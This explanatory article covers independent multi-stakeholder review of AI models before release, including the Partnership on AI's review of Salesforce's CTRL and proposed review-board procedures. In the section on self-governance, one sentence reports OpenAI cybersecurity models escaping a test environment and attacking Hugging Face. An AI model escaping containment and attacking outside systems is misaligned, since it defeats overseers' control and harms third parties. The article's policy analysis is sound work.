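# Independent Pre-Release Review of AI Models by Multi-Stakeholder Bodies

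## What reviewing a model before release means

In a pre-release review of an AI model, people outside the company that built it (the developer) judge whether, when and how the company should release it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the company, whether a few chosen researchers, paying customers or everyone.

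The reviewers in a multi-stakeholder body come from several groups with a stake in the outcome: companies, universities, civil society organisations, the communities a model will affect, and sometimes governments. The body's recommendation is binding if the developer must follow it and advisory if the developer may overrule it.

### What a release decision contains

Releasing a model is rarely a yes-or-no decision. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a 2022 proposal by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, divides the decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. The proposal concerns access for outside researchers, but the same questions apply to release to customers and the general public.

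A developer can release the model itself or the means of building another like it. It can run tests for outside researchers, let them query the model directly, or give them its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training that make the model work. It can also publish a paper, the code or the training data. A detailed enough paper can amount to releasing the model, at least to a rival with the money to rebuild it, though papers seldom contain that much detail.

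A developer can give access to a model to trusted colleagues, to approved applicants, or to the general public. Wider groups are harder to trust but more varied, so they are more likely to find uses and faults that nobody at the company thought of.

When to release a model depends on its test results, which comparable models already exist, and whether anyone has had time to study it. Developers can therefore use staged release, opening a model in steps with a check between them. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while staff and outside partners studied possible harms, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). The method depends on keeping the later stages closed until their checks are done. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service in 2022, but the model's weights leaked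 12 days later.

"How" covers upkeep: whether users can report failures to the developer, and whether the developer warns them before changing or retiring the model.

A recent release illustrates all four answers. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI itself co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

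The order of those steps matters because only some of them are reversible. When people use a model through the company's servers, typically through an application programming interface or API (a channel that lets other software send it requests), the weights stay with the company. The developer can watch for abuse, limit requests, close an account, correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. When the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, points out that websites hosting the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but that determined people will find copies or already have them. The developer also cannot make those people install a corrected version.

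Open weights also weaken a model's safeguards, because users can fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo its safety training. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never make the model closed again. Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further harm, though it does not undo harm already done. The difficulty of undoing a release is the main reason to review models beforehand, and it is a much stronger reason for open weights. Publishing weights can still be worthwhile, because researchers can study them in ways an API does not allow, and hospitals or firms can run the models without sending private data elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

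### Leaving the decision to the developer

Under self-governance, a developer sets and applies its own rules for release, and no outsider takes part in the decision. The rules can be elaborate. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a policy that states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

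The United States relies on this arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories also promised independent audits, but the companies keep the final say, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a self-regulatory framework.

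One objection is that much of the damage from a bad release falls on people who had no part in it. If someone uses a model to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, she bears the cost and it never appears in the developer's accounts. Other companies can suffer as well. In 2026 OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a library of models and data that developers everywhere use, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. (OpenAI had not released the models at that point in the test, so a review timed for the eve of release could have come too late.)

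A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside review relieves that pressure only if most rivals submit to it. If only a few careful firms volunteer, they pay for the review while careless firms get to market first.

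People adapt general-purpose models to so many tasks that, as Liang and colleagues argue, no single organisation can anticipate all the risks or all the benefits. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) add that a developer may have reasons not to look very hard, and they recall the tobacco companies, which hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. The comparison shows what an industry can do under such incentives, but it isn't evidence about any AI company. Better evidence comes from Brundage and colleagues, who report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders find problems insiders miss, but one could accept that and still think the developer alone should decide what to do about them.

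There is a serious case for that view. The developer knows what went into the training data, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly do not. The developer can also act more quickly. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, and a company that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it without convening a panel. The developer also has to answer for the result, and victims can sue it. Anderljung and colleagues, who want more outside scrutiny, still treat developers as the party primarily responsible for safety, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls them "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". A panel with binding powers might blur that responsibility, since a company could defend a harmful release by pointing to the panel's approval.

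The strength of the last point depends on how well the law works. Bengio and colleagues are unsure that existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, because a victim may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the developer, the firms that build on its model and the people who use it. A developer that expects to pay for little of the harm has less reason to prevent it. The developer's superior knowledge makes it a better judge, but also makes its public statements harder for anyone else to check.

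The remaining arguments for self-governance mostly support involving developers and acting quickly. They do not explain why developers should make the decisions alone. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) illustrates this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. Many saw the decision as responsible, but the public had still depended on the discretion of a few executives.

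### Testing, auditing, reviewing and licensing

Outside scrutiny can mean at least four different activities, and people often confuse them. A hypothetical model, Heron, is good at biology and works in forty languages, and its developer plans to publish the weights next month.

An evaluator is a specialist organisation that tests a model and reports what it finds. It might report that Heron refuses nearly all requests for help with dangerous pathogens, that two days of fine-tuning remove the refusals, and that the altered model then gives competent laboratory advice. These findings do not settle whether to publish the model. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the British institute was explicit that it meant its early tests as warning signs, not stamps of safety, and that it left release decisions to others. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*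 describes the institute's results as a snapshot of what a model could do. A clean report is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because testers with little time or limited access miss problems.

An auditor needs a standard to compare against. Suppose Heron's developer has promised, in its safety framework, to test a fine-tuned copy before publishing any weights and to have a named officer approve the results. The auditor reads the records, interviews staff and reports that the test took place but that the officer signed two days before the results came in, which breaches the framework. If the framework had promised less, the same conduct would have passed. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits of the most advanced developers, in which auditors use confidential information to verify the company's safety claims and examine its whole organisation. They also say that auditing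 requires meaningful standards. Such standards are still limited for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the governance of open-weight releases as underdeveloped and calls for concrete, testable criteria.

Pre-release review uses findings like these to give advice about what to do. Heron's reviewers might recommend giving hospitals and universities access through the developer's servers now, immediately publishing a smaller version without the biology skills, and reviewing the full weights again in six months. Two members might dissent because clinics without a reliable internet connection would have to wait. Heron could pass its audit without a single breach and still receive this recommendation, because a developer can keep promises that were inadequate to begin with. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision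 that a risk is acceptable. Pre-release review is one possible way to do this.

A licence is legal permission from a state. The regulator would grant Heron a licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it, and the developer would break the law if it published the weights without one. Medicines are regulated this way. The United States made approval before sale compulsory after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, as Brundage and colleagues recount. American AI developers need no equivalent permission, so in the United States Heron's developer could read the evaluator's report, the audit and the recommendation, and still publish next month as planned.

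### What a multi-stakeholder body adds

People who accept the evaluator's figures on Heron could still disagree about publishing its weights. The weights would help clinics that cannot send patient data abroad and speakers of languages that large companies neglect. They would also help the rare person who wants to make a pathogen, whose victims might live anywhere and might never have used the model. Test results cannot determine how to weigh those benefits against that risk. Tse and colleagues accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk. They add that a capability may be acceptable in a society well prepared to absorb the harm but not in one that is unprepared.

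Members of a multi-stakeholder body come from different circumstances, so together they can judge whose risks and whose benefits count in a way that a technical evaluator, as such, cannot. They can also dispute the list of harms. Solaiman gives the example of sexual content, which one culture may regard as harmless and another may forbid by law. A panel drawn from one country could easily mistake its own view for the neutral one. In Heron's case, a member who works with rural clinics might ask why the evaluator tested refusals only in English.

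Evaluators also make value judgements, starting with the choice of what to measure, and a dozen people on a panel cannot speak for everyone a model might affect. Liang and colleagues respond in part by asking how a community should decide on a release policy rather than what a good policy is, so their answer depends heavily on the procedure being fair. It would take a record of actual reviews to show whether fair procedures also lead to better release decisions.

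That record is short. In 2026, specialist evaluators and governments do most of the outside scrutiny before release. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and accepts computing credits from the laboratories it works with. The British institute evaluates models from those two companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, according to the OECD. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had voluntary agreements with five developers by May 2026. The center faces doubts about its independence because its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing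 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they pick. That overlooks the government institutes, though even they need the developers' consent to test models.

Multi-stakeholder review of a single model is comparatively rare. In an early documented case from 2019, the Partnership on AI, a body with members from industry, universities and civil society, reviewed the software company Salesforce's plan to release a language model called CTRL. In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed a standing board for research access.

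## The Partnership on AI's review of Salesforce's CTRL in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could extend almost any opening sentence into several coherent paragraphs. The largest of its four versions had about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate each other by email or fill social media with abuse. AI researchers at the time usually published their models along with their papers, so this broke with custom. Seven months later Salesforce asked outsiders to review a slightly larger model, CTRL, and then published the whole model at once.

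### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI published the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions generally write more reliably, so the company could study what people did with a small one before deciding about the next. In May, OpenAI also released a collection of texts written by all four versions, which researchers could use to start building detectors for models they could not yet download.

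Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and such discussion had declined by the May release. OpenAI found a few explicit plans for misuse but no sign of large-scale misuse. This kind of monitoring mostly catches amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they could see little of what states and sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

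Four outside institutions also studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University examined how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, from white supremacist manifestos to speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, to see whether it could produce propaganda. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked for statistical traces that identify machine-written text. The standard agreement required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partners supplied findings but did not take part in OpenAI's decisions about release.

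Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accept that secrecy no longer worked once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest. When OpenAI released the last version in November, it cited the minimal evidence of misuse so far. It is hard to say how much the delay helped limit misuse, since anyone could have downloaded the Brown students' model from August onwards.

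### What Salesforce released

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced Salesforce's CTRL on 11 September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. They described CTRL, which had 1.63 billion parameters, as the largest publicly released language model.

An ordinary language model estimates the probability of each next word from the words before it. CTRL also uses a control code, a label that the researchers put in front of each training text to show what kind of text it was. If a user types "A knife" after the code for horror, the model writes a scene from a horror story, and after the code for reviews it writes a customer review of a knife.

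Web addresses also work as control codes. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses for a story about an American president meeting a British prime minister. When the address was dated September 2007, CTRL wrote a news report about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, including a quotation from Blair, who had left office that June. When it was dated 2018, CTRL produced a headline about Donald Trump and Theresa May. This is an example of fine control, as Keskar and colleagues say, but it also suited the model to the first misuse on OpenAI's list. Max Woolf published experiments in making convincing fake news with CTRL before the end of the month, and Solaiman and colleagues cite them.

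Salesforce justified publishing anyway by arguing that defenders need the tools as well. *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the situation to information security, where researchers must be able to examine a threat to guard against it. It also pointed out that CTRL can work in reverse, taking a piece of text and ranking the kinds of training data most likely to have produced it. In the form Salesforce released, this is a weak defence against disinformation. The ranking does not measure whether a statement is true, and adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changes it.

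In the README, the instruction file that accompanies the code, Keskar and colleagues offer two full-sized versions of the model for anyone to download but decline to release the training data. Eight days after the paper, Salesforce added an experimental version that ran on cheaper graphics cards, and less than a week later it added a smaller model and code for fine-tuning. The weights were open from the first day, with no application process and no check between steps, so any contribution from the reviewers had to come before the first release.

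### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit organisation, in 2016 to develop good practice in AI together with people outside the industry. The founding companies funded it at first, and corporate members and charitable foundations fund it now. Salesforce joined in 2017, in the same round as Human Rights Watch and UNICEF. In a response published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon still described itself as a participant in the partnership.

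In 2019 the Partnership, which had not been set up to approve models, was working on norms for publishing AI research that someone might misuse. It hosted a discussion on the subject with OpenAI in March, and OpenAI began working with it on the project in June. According to Solaiman and colleagues, several member organisations were already trying out processes based on the project in its early phases. They report that Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a Partnership steering committee to help design a contest for detecting deepfakes, and that Salesforce used the project in its decision to publish CTRL. The Partnership later turned to deployment as well, releasing guidance in 2023 and expanding it in *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024).

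Salesforce had taken its case to the Partnership on AI, of which it was a member. OpenAI, the best-known advocate of holding models back, was also working at the time on the project behind the review. Both companies drew on that project and reached opposite decisions about models of nearly the same size. This was possible because the project's draft, as far as Salesforce quoted it, consisted of questions for researchers to consider and set no threshold above which a model should stay private.

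### The argument against self-governance

Keskar and colleagues defend the release in a section on ethics near the end of their paper. They regard openness and replicability as central to science, which would normally favour publishing complete results, but they accept that people can put such research to harmful uses. They argue that self-moratoriums, in which scientists agree to pause their own risky work, have a poor historical record, citing a 2012 article by David Kaiser and Jonathan Moreno. They say they therefore sought a wider range of views instead of governing themselves.

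*Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019), a companion paper by three of the five authors, explains the reasoning at more length. It begins with nuclear reactions, recombinant DNA and mutant flu strains, fields in which scientists typically responded to danger by regulating themselves. Kaiser and Moreno had asked whether anyone in such a field can "step outside the excitement and momentum of their own work" and judge a risk objectively. Varshney and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI because researchers train models to beat each other on shared tests and follow the results on public leaderboards. Psychologists have found that specific, difficult goals motivate people best but can also make them neglect everything else. Language researchers were all pursuing the same score, unlike biologists working with recombinant DNA, whose experiments had different goals. In August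 2019 three entries already ranked above the human score on GLUE, a popular language test, and researchers had a harder successor ready.

They also criticize OpenAI in particular for limiting who could have its results without pausing the research itself. They argue that news that something is possible can spur rivals more than a detailed description of how to do it. The replications in Munich and at Brown fit this argument rather well.

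The historical part of the argument is weaker than they make it sound. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers largely kept to it until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year. This self-moratorium seems to have worked, though it was short and led to rules that outsiders could later enforce. A moratorium also differs from what OpenAI did. It stops research, whereas OpenAI was delaying publication, so evidence that moratoriums fail is weak evidence about whether delaying publication does.

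If momentum distorts researchers' judgement, it should distort a decision to publish at least as much as a decision to withhold, since a competitive field rewards goals like publishing the largest model in the world. The argument is a good reason to involve outsiders in the decision, but it does not support publishing everything. A panel that fully accepted it could still have told Salesforce to start with a smaller model, or with a few dozen approved researchers.

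Varshney and colleagues want to replace self-governance with deliberation that includes a broad range of stakeholders and leads to shared norms, and they name the Partnership as already working towards this. The team therefore had a rationale for outside review and had chosen a body to provide it. It had also put its objections to OpenAI's more cautious approach in writing.

### The other precautions

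Besides asking for a review, the Salesforce team carried out a foresight exercise before release, in which it imagined plausible futures and looked for malicious uses of the model in them. It deliberately did not consider how probable these uses were, on the grounds that formal risk assessment has a poor record of predicting the deepest effects of new technology. This approach helps a team notice harms it would otherwise miss, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to publish, because it does not show which harms are likely enough to outweigh the benefits. The team named some general worries, such as the use of generated text to sway political and economic decisions, but published no scenarios.

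The remaining measures follow from the companion paper's discussion of users. Varshney and colleagues recall that rural Americans used Ford's Model T to power washing machines and butter churns, which Ford had not foreseen. People who fine-tune language models are just as inventive, and some will be malicious. On this view, a judgement at release can cover only part of the risk, so the developer has to monitor what happens afterwards.

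Salesforce therefore added a code of conduct, in which it asked people not to use CTRL to promote or profit from violence, hatred, environmental harm, human rights abuses, or anything that ruins people's physical or mental health. The team modelled the code on two ethical licences and intended it to make users stop and think, but acknowledged that it had no legal force. The model's licence was a standard permissive one that allows commercial use, so someone who ignored the code would not have broken any agreement with Salesforce.

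In the README, the team also invited users to email them about how they were using the model and to write proper documentation for anything important they built on it. The team called this monitoring and compared it to the surveillance of a product after it goes on sale. Unlike drug manufacturers, who must report side effects to the regulator, CTRL's users could choose whether to report, and those with something to hide were the least likely to do so. Salesforce does not seem to have published what it learned.

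In April 2020 the team added a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and limits. Salesforce AI Research (2020) lists that card and another for a detector of text written by CTRL. The weights are still being downloaded. DEV.co's *ctrl*, a software vendor's page about the model, lists 116,500 downloads from Hugging Face in 30 days. Automated systems may account for many of those, but the figure gives some idea of how long the effects of a decision made in 2019 can last.

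### What nobody published about the review

The review itself takes up two sentences of the CTRL paper. Experts at the Partnership reviewed the work before release, and in doing so they drew on emerging norms that reflect a broad set of values from across society. Other descriptions do not quite match this one:

- In the README, Keskar and colleagues write that they consulted members of the AI community and that a preview of the Partnership's unpublished project "was considered" before release. Taken literally, this could mean that the team read a draft and thought about it.
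- In its announcement, Salesforce credits a careful review process and "input from experts" at the Partnership. It gives equal credit to external members of its own Ethical Use Advisory Council.
- Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI treat the decision to publish CTRL as a trial of a process that the Partnership was still developing.
- DEV.co summarises the later model card as recording red-teaming by the Partnership, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. This is third-hand, because the card on Hugging Face is itself a rewriting by Hugging Face staff of Salesforce's original, as a note in xurantju's *Update README.md* shows.

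Red-teaming requires access to a working model, but giving input on a release plan may require only a phone call. If the README is the most exact of the four, the Partnership's experts might never have seen CTRL generate text.

Nobody has published the reviewers' names or number, what they saw, how long they had, what they recommended or whether they disagreed. The Partnership appears to have published no account of its own. It is also unclear whether the review was fully multi-stakeholder, since "experts at the Partnership" could mean a panel of people from companies, universities and civil society, or two members of staff. The paper's claim to breadth rests on the norms the experts used, which is weaker than including the affected groups in the review.

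The Ethical Use Advisory Council is just as obscure. It belongs to Salesforce, and the reference to "external members" implies that it has internal ones too. The external members may have been independent-minded, but Salesforce appointed them. Keskar and colleagues thank Kathy Baxter for facilitating the external review, and she also worked for Salesforce. According to the company's staff profile, *Kathy Baxter*, she leads its Ethical AI practice. Her role is not suspicious, since someone at a company has to arrange an outside review, but it means that no outside party is on record as having run any part of the process.

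OpenAI made the GPT-2 release decision alone, but it named its four partners and published the terms on which they worked, along with some of their research. Readers can therefore check what the partners found and dispute how OpenAI used it. Salesforce said that it had gone further and brought outsiders into the decision about CTRL, but readers cannot check that claim.

### Real input or endorsement

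One way to read the case is as a company taking real advice. Salesforce had no obligation to ask anyone, and it did so before release, when advice could still make a difference. The Partnership also left visible traces. The README reprints seven questions from its draft, among them how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story, and which communities the technology would harm. The request for documentation cites another of the Partnership's projects. OpenAI's description of the case as a trial offers some support from outside Salesforce, though OpenAI was a partner in the project and would have been glad to see it in use. (Solaiman and colleagues also thank Lav Varshney, one of CTRL's authors, for comments on their report.)

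The other reading is that Salesforce had already decided and wanted approval. The paper gives openness as the reason for publishing all the models, and never says that they were published because reviewers advised it. According to *Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, Salesforce created the public repository for CTRL's code on 29 August, thirteen days before the paper appeared. Teams often create repositories before a decision is final, so the date proves little. Stronger evidence is that every visible trace of the Partnership is in the material that accompanied the model. Nothing suggests that its experts changed what Salesforce released, to whom or when.

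According to DEV.co's summary of the model card, Salesforce removed undesirable sources from the training data and left out control codes for Instagram and Twitter. The summary does not connect either change to the Partnership. Developers filter data before training, and CTRL learned its control codes during training, which took about two weeks, so reviewers who arrived after the model was finished could not have prompted either change.

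The review changed nothing, but the experts may have examined Salesforce's plan closely and agreed with it. By September 2019 the Brown students' model was already public, and a sensible reviewer could have concluded that withholding CTRL would achieve little. The experts may equally have had doubts that Salesforce overruled, which it was free to do because their comments were purely advisory. There is no published statement from anyone at the Partnership approving of the release, so calling the review an endorsement goes beyond the evidence.

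Most likely, Salesforce's researchers favoured full release from the start, and the Partnership's draft improved the warnings and questions they published with the model. The release plan from before the review and the reviewers' comments could show whether this is right.

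## How a review board would take a case from submission to recommendation

Salesforce never described how the review of CTRL ran, and the Partnership on AI seems to have had no set procedure for it. In May 2022, four Stanford researchers, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich, proposed a foundation models review board, a standing body with its own procedure. (A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-3, that people adapt to many tasks.) Nobody appears to have set up the board, but the plan is detailed enough to take a hypothetical case through, with other proposals filling the gaps.

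### The foundation models review board

In 2022 each developer had its own policy on giving outside researchers access. Meta had just published a model openly, OpenAI offered an API, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models. In Stanford's *Podcast episode*, Liang said that these decisions, while not necessarily a problem individually, lacked legitimacy because each organisation was deciding alone about something that affects everyone.

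The board that Liang and colleagues proposed would handle a case in five steps:

1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal with the goals of the research, the type of access it requires, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. The board reviews the proposal and deliberates, asking the researcher for more information if necessary.
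4. The board recommends that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

A researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages. The board's chairs would assign it to at least three members, one of them from the developer. These reviewers would judge its scientific merit, importance and ethics statement. They could question the researcher during the review and negotiate over access. For example, a researcher who asked for a model's weights might accept an API that allows fine-tuning instead. The chairs would then summarise the reviews and write the recommendation. Liang and colleagues modelled this process on academic peer review and on newer schemes such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which considers the social risks of research projects before they receive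 funding.

Liang and colleagues make three demands on the board's composition. Members must understand both the technology and its social effects. They must represent the wider community, including universities, industry and civil society, and a range of institutions and demographic groups. The board must also be legitimate, so developers cannot dominate it, but Liang and colleagues do not want to exclude them, because a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. All three demands are hard to satisfy in a single case. When only three people review a proposal, the developer has a third of the seats, and the other two reviewers can hardly represent everyone else.

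The developer may depart from the recommendation, but the wider community would know. Liang and colleagues also expect deliberation to reveal information that sometimes changes the developer's mind. They favour openness unless there is a compelling reason for confidentiality, but let the board decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names. The public might therefore learn that a developer had rejected the board's advice but not the reasons on either side, which would make it difficult to judge who was right.

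The plan covers researchers' access to models and explicitly excludes product launches and tests on users. A case begins when a researcher requests access, so the board would never review a developer's plan to release a model publicly, such as Salesforce's. Liang and colleagues see the narrow scope as an advantage because it is easier to weigh risks and benefits for one researcher with one purpose and one kind of access. A board that reviewed the publication of weights would lose this advantage because it could not know who the users would be.

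In June 2022, a month after the proposal, *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years* (2022), published by the researchers' centre, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, described the centre as focused on benchmarking. The board was still only an idea two years later, when *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) mentioned it among related proposals. Mozilla thinks that developers should not have the final say over which researchers get access, and that a legal mandate may be necessary because some developers had been reluctant to work even with the British government's institute.

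### A board for early access and a pool of experts

The same Stanford centre had suggested a different body a year earlier, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). A neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets to use a model early in its release. A developer that chooses its own early users invites charges of favouritism and of managing its publicity, and the users may withhold unflattering results for fear of losing access. A neutral board could choose users from a wider range of disciplines and sectors, and they would have less reason to fear losing access.

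Later experience suggests this worry was reasonable. OpenAI gave 50 outside researchers access to GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Mozilla reports that the company acknowledged a bias towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. But the staged release board would have nothing to do unless the developer had already decided to release in stages.

A third idea, from the Partnership on AI's project on publication norms, was to keep a pool of experts and invite a suitable group for each case. The pool might contain security specialists, social scientists, ethicists, risk analysts, representatives of affected communities and science fiction writers, who have practice imagining dystopias. The experts would help a research team decide how to release its work, and would sign strict non-disclosure agreements to ease companies' worries about leaks to competitors.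 Teams that followed the advice might receive a certificate.

Of the three designs, this is the closest to what Salesforce says it did in 2019 and the only one in which a developer brings its own release plan. The non-disclosure agreements are a drawback because they would prevent experts from revealing that a developer had ignored them. The public could learn something from a missing certificate only if people knew that the developer had asked for a review. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (May 2021) still listed a database of experts as further work and noted that some of the experts might have no employer or funder to cover their time.

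| | Foundation models review board | Staged release board | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | A researcher's proposal | A staged release that the developer has planned | A request for advice |
| Who judges it | At least three members, including the developer | A neutral third party | Experts picked for the case |
| Question | Should this project get access? | Who gets early access? | How should the team release its work? |
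| Who decides | The developer, with departures visible | The board | The developer |
| Openness | Public by default | Not specified | Non-disclosure agreements |

### Choices to settle before the first case

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the decisions that founders of such a board have to make. It focuses on a board that one company sets up to oversee itself, but most of the questions are the same for an independent body.

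A board can write general rules for releases, review particular models, or do other work, such as advising the company's directors or protecting whistleblowers. It can be part of the company or a legally separate organisation. A board inside the company finds things out more easily, but management can disband it. A separate organisation is more independent, can serve several developers and learn from all of them, and can hold each one to a contract. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this, because it takes power away from them.

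The contract determines whether the board's decisions are binding. Even if they are, the board cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. When Schuett and colleagues were writing, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram. The founders also have to decide who votes, what majority is needed, and how many members must be present. The board needs money, its members' time, information from the company, and access to outside experts.

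The rest of this section follows an invented case through a board that combines these designs. The board is an independent nonprofit with twelve members. Developers who join agree by contract to submit any plan to publish a model's weights, wait up to 30 days for the board's advice, and answer it in writing, though they do not have to follow it.

### Trigger and submission

The case is Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, whose developer wants to publish the weights in six weeks.

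Without the contract, the case could end here, because the developer would not have to tell the board about its plan. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced, without consulting the board, that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools, and nine of the eleven members resigned. They could object publicly, but it was too late to advise on the decision.

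A board therefore needs a trigger, an event that starts a review whether or not the developer wants one. The trigger could be a test result. Tse and colleagues use "yellow lines", early-warning levels at which a developer should tighten its precautions. They think evaluations before release should set off alarms sooner when the weights will be open, because the developer cannot step in afterwards. But the developer usually runs the tests, which makes a test result a weaker trigger. Heron's contract instead uses a plan to publish weights, because such a plan is harder to overlook.

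The trigger must also come early enough for the board to deliberate before release. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for bodies that can veto the use of AI, includes a trigger that takes effect when researchers release their work to a public repository. That would be too late for open weights, since people could download copies while the body was still deliberating. Even six weeks leaves little time for review. If Heron's contract had required the developer to notify the board when training began, the reviewers could have prepared their questions months ago.

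The developer's submission follows the form that Liang and colleagues suggest, but with a release plan instead of a research plan. In three pages, the developer explains what it wants to publish, for whom, when and how, which alternatives it considered, and how it would respond to misuse. It attaches the evaluator's report, which includes the finding that two days of fine-tuning remove Heron's refusals.

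This submission is frank, and the board must be careful not to punish that. The Partnership on AI warns conferences against judging a paper only by the severity of the risks its authors disclose, because authors would learn to hide them. If Heron's developer is treated more harshly than a rival who omitted the fine-tuning test, the next submission will omit it too. The board can avoid this by requiring the same tests from everyone. It also needs sources besides the submission, since a company can bury an important fact in a long document, as Schuett and colleagues point out. They add that a company's own staff may test less thoroughly because they are relying on the board.

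### Choosing the reviewers

The chairs choose five people: a biosecurity specialist, a machine-learning professor, a doctor who works with rural clinics, an advocate for speakers of neglected languages, and a representative of the developer. The professor is advising a competitor, so he steps aside for another. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have a confidential panel of five to seven members check the evidence behind safety claims in research papers. The panel's written statement would list any members who, like the professor, had recused themselves.

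In the same proposal, a panel's capacity is the number of members multiplied by the hours each can give. Schuett and colleagues describe boards whose members work anything from an hour or two a week to full time. For Heron, five reviewers who each give two hours a week would have 60 hours between them over six weeks, and at 15 hours a week they would have 450. They would have less in practice, because the developer needs some of the six weeks to act on their advice.

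A board can also lose weeks to its own rules:

- Meta's Oversight Board has to give members eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person, which is longer than Heron's whole schedule. (Two days are normally enough for a remote meeting.)
- Axon's board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between.
- Google planned four meetings a year for its external council on AI, which it shut down a week after announcing it.

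*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* gives its veto body 30 days from the submission of an assessment. With the same limit, Heron's reviewers would report 12 days before the planned release.

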